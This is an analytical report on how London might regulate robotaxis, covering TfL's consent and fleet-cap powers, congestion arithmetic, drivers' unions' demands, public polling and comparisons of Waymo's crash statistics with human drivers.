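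The committee regards the present permit system as an interim arrangement for small trials. Its main recommendation is that, when the full regulations take effect, the government should let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit the size of fleets, EconoTimes reported. Until then, the committee wants TfL to use its guidance on consent to secure data sharing and compulsory monitoring of the miles that cars drive empty. On 3 December, the Assembly also called on the mayor and TfL to research a "public transport-led model" for the technology (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

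None of this binds the government or TfL. The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, had a firm view before the investigation began. In her response to DfT's consultation on the permits, she wrote that her "overriding concern" was that supporting automated vehicles "simply bakes in priority for motor vehicles" (Russell, in *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*). The October report represents the whole committee, but Russell was probably hard to persuade.

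### What Khan and TfL want

Sadiq Khan, the mayor, says he is neither "an alarmist" nor "an evangelical". He asked at a question session with the Assembly whether London should limit the number of automated vehicles and how they would affect congestion and air quality, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. While lobbying ministers for more powers, he has raised the possibility of a cap without proposing a number. He had acknowledged in a written answer published in December 2025 that there was no real evidence yet of how driverless cars would affect other forms of transport in London, according to Highways News' *London's mayor says he'll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*.

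Khan also told the Assembly that "we have no regulatory powers over these automated vehicles". This is nearly true of trials. TfL tells companies that they do not always need its permission to run one, and Waymo was able to bring 100 cars to London for testing. But Khan's claim is wrong about driverless passenger services, which TfL can block.

In April TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, said the cars could have "significant safety benefits" but warned that the city would permit them only if they did not increase congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* (2026). If TfL applied that test literally, it might have to refuse almost any service that put more cars on the road. Companies need to know how much extra traffic TfL would consider too much, and over what area.

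In October, TfL was drafting guidance that could set out its criteria for deciding applications, and Wright expected the committee's recommendations to inform it. TfL does not appear to have published the guidance by early December. It has not yet had to decide an application without published criteria because, according to Wright, none of the three groups planning London services had formally applied to DVSA by mid-October.

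TfL also objects to its lack of control after it consents to a permit. Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, told the committee that TfL could not attach conditions because it does not issue the permit, and that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

### One national standard, with a local veto

DfT answered the committee's questions in June, before the committee had reported. Connick wrote that national permitting came from a recommendation of the Law Commissions and that it leaves local authorities "appropriate influence" over how services fit their road networks and transport strategies. He added that DfT would keep the arrangement under review "as deployments scale". That leaves room for something like the committee's proposal, which is also meant for the period after the pilots.

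Wright thinks the politics may have become more favourable too. Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis, but Andy Burnham's team seems to have been uneasy about the pace. Wright expects Burnham to find the argument for devolving the powers appealing.

The industry fears local rules that differ from place to place, although techUK accepts that local authorities should consent to services and influence how they run. The employers' group BusinessLDN warned that fragmented decisions and long uncertainty could lead operators to put other cities first. But it also asked for strong controls on empty mileage, comprehensive data sharing, and road pricing that better reflects congestion (Richardson, 2026, *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*). The city's employers and politicians agree on several controls, though employers are much keener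 for the services to start.

The argument for a national standard is strong for the vehicle itself, because it would be wasteful for every council to examine the same software, and most could not do it well. The argument is much weaker for fleet size. The right number of cars depends on local streets, and a company can run 30 in one city and 300 in another without changing the cars. The present system already allows differences between areas, since each licensing authority can refuse a robotaxi service for its own reasons.

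Giving TfL full control of permits would create a different problem, because TfL also runs London's bus network through its franchises and would be licensing a competitor. TfL already has this conflict of interest when it decides whether to consent to a permit, but if it could also withdraw permits, it could close a service that people already used. As one compromise, DVSA could keep issuing permits while cities gained the power to attach local conditions and limit numbers. Companies would still need only one assessment of their vehicles.

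### Can a yes or no do the work of a cap?

Transport for London (TfL) can mostly limit the size of a single company's robotaxi fleet, because it can negotiate the number of cars before it consents, and again before the company adds more. This gives TfL more control over robotaxis than over minicabs. TfL has said for years that it cannot cap minicab numbers, because the law obliges it to license every qualifying vehicle and driver.

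When TfL limited Uber and Wayve's supervised trial to 15 cars, *London ‘robocab’ cap sparks awkward question*, in the trade publication TaxiPoint, asked why TfL could not limit ordinary minicabs in the same way. It suggested that TfL might say the limit came from the trial's approval rather than TfL's general licensing powers. The question matters for traffic as well as fairness, because extra minicabs could fill the same streets if TfL capped only robotaxis. The committee has been consistent, having called for a cap on private hire vehicles in October 2025.

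Consent works less well when several companies want to share a limited number of places. Suppose TfL decides that inner London can take 300 robotaxis and consents to three companies running 100 each. A fourth then offers a better service, with more cars in neglected suburbs and fewer empty miles. TfL cannot shrink the other fleets to make room, so it must either turn the newcomer away or exceed its own limit. A legal power to set fleet sizes would let it reallocate places over time to the companies that used them best.

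Conditions are even harder to enforce. If a company breaks a promise it made to win consent, TfL can report this to DVSA, which plans an online portal for such feedback, according to *Automated passenger service permits*. But DVSA decides whether to act. There may also be no promise to enforce if a problem arises that nobody considered during the talks, such as cars queuing outside a new concert venue.

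TfL would still have some influence, because a company that hoped to expand would want its goodwill. That influence would fade once the company had all the cars it wanted. Calderato's description of TfL's role is therefore slightly too bleak for the early years.

Consent is thus a fair substitute for a cap while pilots are few and small and permits last 12 to 18 months, but it would work poorly for large competing fleets on five-year permits. The committee's timing therefore makes sense, although ministers would need to settle the new powers before they finish the permanent rules.

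A cap on vehicles is also only a rough way to limit traffic. Richardson cites an estimate, apparently from Uber, that one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers. If that held in London, 300 robotaxis could carry as many passengers as 1,200 minicab drivers, so a cap that looked strict might still allow a lot of driving. A limit on miles, or a charge for each mile at busy times, would limit traffic more directly. A charge could also cover minicabs and private cars, and London already charges drivers to enter its centre.

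### Would robotaxis make traffic worse?

The mayor's transport strategy aims to cut London's traffic by up to 15% and have people make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. Ableman told the committee that he was "not totally convinced" a fleet of cars with nobody in them would help. He warned that if their numbers grew unchecked, the cars could delay buses, which could lead more people to drive and so delay the buses further.

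He did not think this was imminent, and he thought policymakers had time to get the rules right while the technology is expensive and fleets are small. The figures support his view. Fifty robotaxis that each did the work of four drivers would replace the work of 200, and London has 120,000 private hire drivers. A pilot of that size could block a particular street but would hardly affect traffic across the city.

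#### Evidence from American cities

Jeff Tumlin, who was San Francisco's director of transportation when robotaxis arrived there, told the committee that the cars had increased congestion, according to Wolmar (2026) in *London is the big test for driverless cars*. Tumlin said this was largely because cautious cars stop in the road when they cannot decide what to do. Wolmar had met the same problem while cycling in London, where a test car was stuck in a one-way street because it could not tell whether a parking car was in its way.

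Tumlin was well placed to see the effects, but his testimony, as Wolmar reports it, doesn't include a figure for how much traffic the cars added. Wolmar has written a book against driverless cars, and one stuck car is little evidence of how often cars get stuck. Developers may also be able to make their software less hesitant. Trips without passengers will be harder to eliminate, because a taxi has to get from one passenger to the next with or without a driver.

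According to Uber figures cited by Richardson, the number of trips has increased in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and human drivers take bookings through the same app. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete with separate robotaxi networks, "driver utilisation", the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger, has fallen. If they drive around while they wait, some of the extra empty mileage will come from human drivers.

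Both findings suggest more traffic without proving it. The additional trips might have replaced journeys in private cars, and the waiting drivers might have parked. Measuring the effect on traffic would require knowing how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Uber also has a commercial reason to favour the shared-app model, which looks better in its figures.

#### A worked example

If a robotaxi drives two miles empty to collect a passenger and then four miles to the destination, it adds six miles of driving to the roads. The net effect on traffic depends on which journey the trip replaces.

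| How the passenger would have travelled | Vehicle miles without the robotaxi | Vehicle miles with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By bus, which runs anyway | 0 extra | 6 | +6 |
| In their own car | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| By minicab, with the same empty leg | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Replacing the bus trip adds three times as much traffic as replacing the car trip. If the company eliminated the empty leg, replacing the car trip would add no traffic, but replacing the bus trip would still add four miles. Controls on empty mileage are therefore worth having, but they would remove only a third of the extra traffic from people who switch from buses. A city worried about congestion should care even more about which passengers the service attracts than about empty mileage.

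The example omits some ways robotaxis could reduce traffic. Two people who would have driven separately might share one, and private cars may circle the block looking for parking. Most importantly, BusinessLDN expects robotaxis to make people less reliant on owning a car. Someone who gave up their car might replace some of their four-mile drives with robotaxi trips, which would each add two miles of traffic, and the rest with bus trips, which would each save four. Traffic would fall if they took the bus for more than a third of those journeys.

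Oslo's approach looks better on the same arithmetic. If a commuter who used to drive ten miles into town took a robotaxi one mile to the station instead, and the robotaxi drove half a mile empty to reach them, total driving would fall by 8.5 miles. But if the commuter used to catch a bus to the station, it would rise by 1.5 miles. Ableman's plan would therefore work best where few buses run, and a service that covered the whole city would probably attract many people who already had a good alternative.

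### What the pilots' mileage reports could settle

The records of total and empty mileage that permit holders must keep should produce useful results much sooner than the safety data will. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day, on trips like the one in the example, would make about 830 passenger trips a day, or 25,000 a month. Within weeks, officials could say with some confidence what share of the miles were empty, and when and where that share was highest.

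They would have to be careful about applying the result to a larger service. A small fleet has fewer cars near any given passenger, so its cars may travel further between jobs than those in a fleet of thousands. Officials should also compare the figure with the empty mileage of ordinary minicabs in the same areas. Uber could help, since its app sends both conventional and self-driving cars to customers in London.

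Mileage records cannot show how passengers would otherwise have travelled, so someone would have to ask them, perhaps with one question in the app at the end of the ride. If passengers answered accurately, a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share who would have taken a bus to within about three percentage points. DfT's guidance, published in March, mentions congestion as a possible subject for reports on the pilots, but the department was then still developing its framework for those reports. TfL does not have to wait for the framework. Before giving consent, it could ask each company to run such a survey and to share the results and its mileage records.

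The effect on bus speeds will take longer to measure. A few dozen cars would change speeds too little to distinguish from the effects of roadworks, weather and ordinary variation in traffic, so TfL may have to decide on the first large fleets before it knows how much they would delay its buses.

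## The case for stopping or slowing: drivers, campaigners and the public

London's politicians mostly want control over robotaxis, but many of the city's professional drivers want the mayor or the government to slow their introduction or ban them permanently. On 24 June, members of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) repeatedly interrupted a London Assembly hearing with Waymo and Wayve until security officers removed them. Some of the members asked why drivers had not been invited to speak, according to TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL*. The transport committee did hear from the taxi and private hire trades at other points in its investigation.

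### What the objectors say

Their main complaint is that the government has planned for self-driving cars without planning for the people they may replace. Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, general secretary of the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), said there were "no retraining programmes, no transition plans, no income protections", according to Highways News' *Union declares “state of emergency” over robotaxis*. DfT's permit scheme does not require operators to help the drivers they replace.

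Most taxi and private hire drivers are self-employed, so they would get no redundancy pay, and a driver who had borrowed to buy a car would still have to repay the loan. The savings would go to companies and perhaps passengers, which drivers could reasonably call unfair even if the country gained overall. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) adds that driving a taxi has benefits that passengers do not always notice and a retraining course might not replace.

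Other objectors resent private companies testing their products on public streets. In Harlesden, north-west London, local councillors are leading a campaign against Waymo with support from the Brent Green Party, the ADCU and a group called Pull the Plug. The campaigners said in a statement on the local blog Wembley Matters (2026) that they welcomed useful innovation but opposed London becoming "a testing ground for Silicon Valley experiments".

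The dispute intensified after a Waymo car drove through a police cordon in Harlesden on 22 April. Waymo said a test driver had been in full manual control, DM News reported, so the incident is weak evidence about the software. The campaigners' wider objection, which does not depend on the incident, is that Waymo needed no permission from residents or TfL to test there, and that it gains a product while residents put up with the extra traffic and any risk.

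IWGB exaggerates when it calls the rollout a "total privatisation of our public transport system", because minicab firms already use the roads for profit and TfL's buses and trains would keep running. The risk of dependence is a better argument. London Assembly's *Call for evidence* (2026) mentions experts' fears of "proprietary lock-in", in which a city comes to rely on a few private, possibly foreign, companies for its transport. If robotaxis forced most minicab drivers out of the trade, London could not quickly bring them back after a company raised its fares or left. This is a good reason to settle the terms while fleets are small.

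Alex Marshall, IWGB's president, also said that Londoners "have not even been consulted". DfT consulted the public in 2025, but only about how the permits should work, and just two trade unions replied. Nobody formally asked Londoners whether they wanted the services. TfL could partly answer the complaint by consulting the public on its guidance about consent before finalising it.

### A halt, a pause or conditions?

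The objectors agree on much of what is wrong but want different things. IWGB wants the rollout stopped, and its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, sets no conditions for resuming it. Freitas's petition to Parliament, *Stop the introduction of driverless cars*, asks the government to prohibit commercial driverless services. It had passed 1,000 signatures when TaxiPoint covered it, and needs 10,000 for a government response.

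The campaigning network Organise is less clear about whether it wants to stop robotaxis or only slow their introduction. Its *Stop the robotaxi rollout for good* invites people to email the mayor, Sadiq Khan, and almost 5,000 of its members have signed a related petition. But the email's specific requests are for a pause and a consultation, which would be pointless if Organise had ruled out robotaxis for good.

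| Group | Main demand | What it wants before services go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IWGB | Stop the rollout | It sets no conditions for going ahead |
| Freitas's petition | Ban commercial driverless services | Priority for protecting jobs and ensuring public safety |
| Organise | Pause new permits | A safety and employment framework written with drivers' help, then a public consultation |
| Harlesden campaign | Pause the rollout | Transparent safety standards and strict protections for workers |
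| ADCU | Pause the rollout | A transition plan, job guarantees, fair licensing rules and talks with unions |
| GMB, a general union | Delay services without drivers | A plan that protects drivers and holds operators accountable |

The ADCU put its demand for a pause to Andy Burnham in July, just before he became prime minister, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. Black-cab drivers are also resisting, as Matanović (2026) reported in *U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija*, a Croatian newspaper article headlined with a prediction that the cars would be stuck until Christmas.

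Burnham's government could change the law or the permit policy, but Khan has less power than several of these campaigns imply. He cannot pause permits, because DVSA issues them. If TfL announced that it would refuse consent to every service, whatever the details, a company could ask a court to review that policy. No company appears to have a permit yet, so a pause would have changed nothing on the streets.

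Several campaigners want Khan to copy Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. IWGB says Mamdani "stopped the rollout", while the Harlesden campaign says the city paused Waymo's permits and halted further driverless trials. Even if the second account is right, Khan could not do the same, because a British trial with a safety driver needs no permit that he could suspend.

The GMB union's demand is the easiest for ministers to meet. David McMullen, a senior organiser, called driverless services "premature" until there is a plan to support drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber robo-cab rollout ‘PREMATURE’ without plan to protect drivers, warns GMB Union*. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the London Assembly, is also open to robotaxis in principle but said London "must not be afraid to say no" if they cannot meet everyone's needs.

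### How many drivers could lose work?

The Irish Times reported in September that London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private hire drivers. That is about 120,000 in total, a figure some accounts give for private hire drivers alone. The Assembly's call for evidence gives a total of over 380,000 for both trades, evidently for the whole country.

Campaigners often use these totals as if they were forecasts of job losses. Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* reports that delegates at GMB's conference heard that automated vehicles put more than 300,000 private hire jobs at risk. Freitas's petition mentions over 400,000 livelihoods. These figures count almost everyone who holds a licence, so they would be accurate forecasts only if robotaxis replaced nearly every driver, including those in small towns where no company has announced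 a service.

The present effect on drivers' jobs is close to zero. Uber and Wayve's trial can have up to 15 cars, or one for every 7,000 private hire drivers in London, and each car needs a licensed driver. If the companies removed those drivers, and each car did the work of about four people, as the estimate cited by BusinessLDN suggests, the fleet would replace about 60 drivers, or 0.06% of London's private hire workforce.

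On the same assumption, replacing all 105,000 drivers would take about 26,000 robotaxis. Waymo's entire American fleet of just over 3,000 could do the work of about 12,000 drivers, or 11% of London's private hire workforce. Mass unemployment among drivers is therefore not imminent, but a fleet that size could take a noticeable share of their work. The unions have good reason to look beyond the trial. IWGB points out that Uber has committed £10 billion to driverless cars, which is far more than it would need to run 15 of them.

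The effect on drivers depends as much on how fast robotaxi fleets grow as on how large they become. If 5% of London's private hire drivers left the trade each year and nobody replaced them, there would be room for about 1,300 robotaxis a year without pushing out anyone who wanted to stay. But TfL has to license every qualified applicant, so new drivers could keep joining a shrinking market. A serious forecast would need to estimate how fast fleets will grow, whether lower fares will attract more passengers, and how many people will enter or leave the trade regardless of robotaxis.

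Drivers could lose a good deal of income before any of them lost a job. Suppose a driver takes £1,000 a week in fares and spends £400 on the car, insurance and other costs. If robotaxis took 10% of the fares and the costs stayed the same, the driver's income would fall from £600 to £500, about 17%. The driver would still be working, so a count of licences would not show the loss. GMB's conference called for a law to protect drivers from lower earnings as well as job losses.

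#### What has happened in American cities

San Francisco should be a good place to look for these effects. Waymo provided around one in four of the city's ride-hailing trips, more than Lyft, according to unofficial estimates from 2025 cited in the Assembly's call for evidence.

Drivers would have lost a quarter of their trips if the total number of trips had stayed the same, but none if it had grown by a third. The Uber figures cited by BusinessLDN suggest that some drivers did lose out, because they spent less of their working time with a passenger in cities where they competed with separate robotaxi networks. Total trips rose in the cities with a shared app, but robotaxis might account for all of that rise. None of these figures shows how many drivers left or what the rest earned.

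Hourly earnings after costs and the number of people still driving would be much better evidence. TfL and the app companies could start recording both in London now. Without figures from before the first driverless service, it will be hard to tell whether robotaxis caused any fall in drivers' pay.

### Who would pay to help drivers?

The unions' proposals range from training to guaranteed work. GMB wants retraining and redeployment. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, its regional organiser Matthew Wright urged DfT and TfL to start planning before self-driving vehicles are deployed. The ADCU also wants income protection and job guarantees. The Assembly's transport committee recommended that TfL seek a fair transition and funding for the trade.

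Some former drivers could find work with robotaxi fleets, which need staff and could use their knowledge of the streets and the customers. But a company that needed as many workers as before would lose much of the saving from removing drivers. Most displaced drivers would therefore have to find work elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to train them only for jobs with robotaxi fleets.

Nobody has agreed to fund support for drivers. GMB wants operators to be "accountable" for the disruption, but expects TfL and the government to produce a plan for dealing with it. In a statement for the launch of Uber and Wayve's service, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, mentioned investment, skills and the "important role" of existing workers, but not money for drivers. City Hall went further in December 2025, saying that automation would not come at the expense of jobs, according to TaxiPoint. The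 mayor, Sadiq Khan, will struggle to keep that promise, because he does not issue the permits and operators expect to save money by replacing drivers. His AI and Jobs Taskforce is working on how to assess and reduce the effect on private hire drivers, TaxiPoint reported.

A charge on each robotaxi trip would make the companies and their passengers pay. In the earlier example, 50 cars made about 830 trips a day. A charge of £1 a trip would raise about £300,000 a year, or £1,500 for each of the 200 drivers whose work those cars could do. That might pay for a short course, but it would replace only a small part of a driver's lost income. A higher charge could replace more of it but would make the rides less attractive.

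TfL probably could not impose such a charge through the consent process, since it cannot attach conditions to a permit. A company could volunteer a contribution during early talks, but a payment in return for consent might lead to a legal challenge, so ministers would do better to legislate. The money would also arrive only after the cars were in service, whereas GMB wants help in place beforehand. The government could fund the first courses and recover the cost from operators later.

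### What the public thinks

More Londoners oppose robotaxis than support them. YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults in the capital online for the Greater London Authority (GLA) from 12 to 19 June 2026, and weighted the results to represent all adult Londoners. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found that 42% opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London "in principle", 29% supported it, and 29% took neither side or did not know. The 13-point gap is too large to be a chance result in a sample of this size.

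Twenty-nine per cent said they were likely to use the vehicles, though these people were not necessarily the ones who supported them. Men, people aged 35 to 49, inner Londoners and private renters were more likely to support the vehicles and to expect to use them.

YouGov let respondents choose up to three concerns. The most common was how a vehicle would respond to unexpected situations (48%), followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). A quarter chose job losses. Only 6% chose congestion, which greatly worries London's transport planners. But the limit of three choices can hide other concerns. Just 7% chose privacy, for example, although only 17% trusted the companies with their personal data.

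National polls appear to show more opposition, but their questions differ. When YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Great Britain in January whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, 62% said no and 20% said yes. The question covered private cars as well as taxis. It was about permission rather than support, so it comes closer than the London poll to measuring demand for a ban. Neither poll offered GMB's preferred option of allowing the services once drivers have protection.

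In a separate YouGov survey of 1,000 British adults, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if the price and convenience were the same. Operators hope to offer a cheaper or more convenient ride, so the survey doesn't show how many customers they would get. The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* found that 40% of UK adults would consider using a driverless taxi in a city.

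Some people object on principle. Nearly a third of 2,000 UK adults told the comparison website Go.Compare in January that they would avoid autonomous taxis because they opposed replacing human drivers with machines, according to GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon*. A fair deal for drivers might win these people over even if a good safety record does not.

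#### Does riding in one change minds?

All these polls took place before Londoners could book a ride in a Wayve car, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried. In San Francisco, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in June 2024, 42% of registered voters in a 2026 poll called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% a bad thing. *London's robotaxi race has a consumer adoption problem*, by the market research firm Kadence, warns against treating the difference from London as proof that experience of the cars changed people's minds, because the samples and questions differ. San Franciscans may also have been keener on the technology from the start.

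Kadence recommends recruiting Londoners, including opponents, before a commercial launch and following up with them after their first ride. Uber could run a simpler study now. More than 140,000 of its London customers have asked to improve their chances of getting a Wayve car, but there are so few cars that most will not get one soon. Uber could compare survey answers from customers who were offered a Wayve car with those from similar customers who were not. This would show whether the offer of a ride changed the minds of people already willing to try one, but it would cover only rides with a driver at the wheel.

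## Do safety records from other countries carry over to British roads?

Londoners' most common worries about robotaxis are about safety. Ministers often reply that human error contributes to 88% of collisions on UK roads. DfT's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* repeats this figure without a source. There is much better evidence that driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers, but nearly all of it comes from one company in a few American cities.

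### Where the 88% comes from

Ministers were already using the figure in May 2022, according to Insurance Times' *88% of road collisions caused by human error* (2022). The wording has changed over time. In *Driverless Vehicles*, a written answer to Parliament, Lightwood (2025) called human error "a contributory factor". The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* narrowed the term to "human driver error".

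"Contributory factor" is a term from police collision records, which are probably the source. The UK government's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* explains that an officer who attends a collision can choose up to six factors that they think contributed to it. Officers usually judge from what they see at the scene and do not have to investigate fully first. In 2024, the records covered 66% of the collisions reported to police.

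The factors that officers record for a collision depend partly on which list they use. Police forces are moving from a list of 77 factors to one of 37. In 2024, officers using the old list recorded poor behaviour or inexperience in 63% of collisions, and those using the new list recorded it in 75%. Counts of human error also include mistakes by people other than drivers, because officers can attribute factors to pedestrians. The most common factor, recorded in about half of collisions, is that a driver, rider or pedestrian failed to look properly.

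Even if the 88% is accurate, automation would not prevent 88% of collisions. A robotaxi removes only the mistakes of the driver it replaces. Other people can still drive into it or step in front of it, and its software can make mistakes too. Many collisions also have several causes, such as a driver going too fast on a slippery road. The UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* itself rejects "the flawed idea that drivers alone bear responsibility".

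Similar percentages have circulated for decades. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre that studies law and technology, lists a British study from 1980 that attributed 95% of crashes to human error or impairment. Forecasts of what automation would prevent are much lower. According to ETSC's *Automation could reduce collisions by 22% by 2040 say UK researchers* (2019), the transport research company TRL expected 22% fewer collisions by 2040, with automated and ordinary vehicles sharing the roads. Fitting ordinary vehicles with technology that helps drivers keep to the speed limit might prevent 30% of collisions.

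### Waymo's American record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, whoever was at fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It puts the reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone at 95%.

A standard calculation from Waymo's published rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes. The reduction in deaths and serious injuries is less certain, with an interval of about 85% to 99%, because it is based on about three actual crashes compared with 58 expected ones.

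| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Involving no other vehicle or person | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The results for pedestrians and cyclists matter most for London. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes is unsurprising, since a car can do little to stop someone driving into the back of it.

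To estimate crash rates for human drivers, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and traffic figures from the counties where its cars run. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. These rates vary widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The researchers also allowed for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to American police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

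A more serious limitation is that Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, whereas the British legal standard is a careful and competent driver. Waymo has no mileage figures for such drivers either, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. Its 82% improvement on the average is large enough that its cars could also beat a careful driver, but it does not prove that they would.

Waymo produced these figures about its own product. Its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations.

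### What outside researchers have found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% lower. The researchers took crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and counted only those that a person would normally report to the police. They found 64 in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Collision Repair Mag. With 64 driverless crashes, the 95% interval for the overall reduction is about 60% to 76%.

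The institute's paper, *Rise of the machines*, also compares rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. The 40% figure is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid blame by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance in which average drivers would have about two such crashes.

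The San Francisco result is the most worrying for London because San Francisco is the densest of the four cities. But Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest in any of its cities.

 

Both figures could be right. IIHS included crashes that damaged only vehicles, and its data ended in 2024, when Waymo had driven far fewer miles. Waymo also gives extra weight to busy districts, which probably raises the human crash rate it compares itself with. Until someone explains the gap, a British official should not assume that the higher figure will apply in London.

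#### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are useful because, unlike crash counts, they reflect who was liable. However, Waymo helped conduct the study, so it was not independent.

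NAMIC, a trade body for American insurers, says its members still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

#### A study that needs no mileage

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method doesn't require mileage data, so Jang, who lists no institutional affiliation, could include every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle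 from behind about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them.

Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts, and it got the crash type right in about 74% of the cases that could be checked. The finding on turning crashes is therefore less certain than the one on rear-end crashes, which relies on the reports' structured fields.

Waymo's record is not evidence that a rival's software is safe, and none of these crash-rate comparisons covers Wayve or Baidu. Under Jang's stricter definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involved Waymo. Wayve's London cars still have drivers, and Baidu's experience in China would need a comparison with Chinese drivers and an outside check.

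### Are the comparisons fair?

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported the doubts of several independent researchers in January. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses that complaint, but it still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that companies write themselves.

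#### Empty cars

Waymo's cars drive about half their miles in California with no passengers, so there is often nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that this explained about 42% of the difference in how often the more serious crashes injured someone.

Miles driven without passengers cannot explain most of Waymo's overall result. If half the miles were empty and every injury crash happened during the other half, the injury rate with a passenger on board would be 1.34 per million miles. That is twice the published rate but still 64% below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired fell by 82%.

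#### Easier streets

Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Half of its crashes in the IIHS data happened where the limit was below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026).

Waymo and IIHS both excluded freeways from their figures for human drivers, which removes the most obvious mismatch. Waymo also adjusts for location, which corrects for some of the other differences, but it does not adjust for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. Slow streets matter less in a comparison with inner London, where robotaxis would also drive slowly.

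#### Changing software

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks companies should restart their crash statistics after every major software update, because an update could make the cars more dangerous. Waymo replies that it tests each major update thoroughly. Restarting the count would leave too few miles to measure crash rates reliably, but combining results from every version could hide a recent decline in safety. Publishing results for the latest version alongside the total would help with both problems.

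#### Too few miles to judge deaths

When Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used this calculation to argue that Waymo's record was nothing to celebrate.

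Two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. The 95% interval runs from one fatal crash every 18 million miles to one every 520 million, so Waymo could have been far worse or far better than human drivers. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need around two billion miles. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet judge deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

#### Safer miles, but more of them

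Zipper also argues that safer cars could lead to more crashes if people made more car journeys (Streetsblog NYC, *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox*, 2026). Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefits. But the effect on safety depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled.

In the earlier example, a robotaxi drove six miles to carry a passenger four miles. If it had 82% fewer crashes per mile than a human driver, those six miles would carry about the same risk as one mile of human driving. Crashes would increase only if nearly three-quarters of passengers switched from buses and the rest from their own cars. If the reduction were 35%, as IIHS found in San Francisco, the six miles would carry almost as much risk as a four-mile trip in the passenger's own car, and crashes would increase if just one passenger in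 40 switched from a bus.

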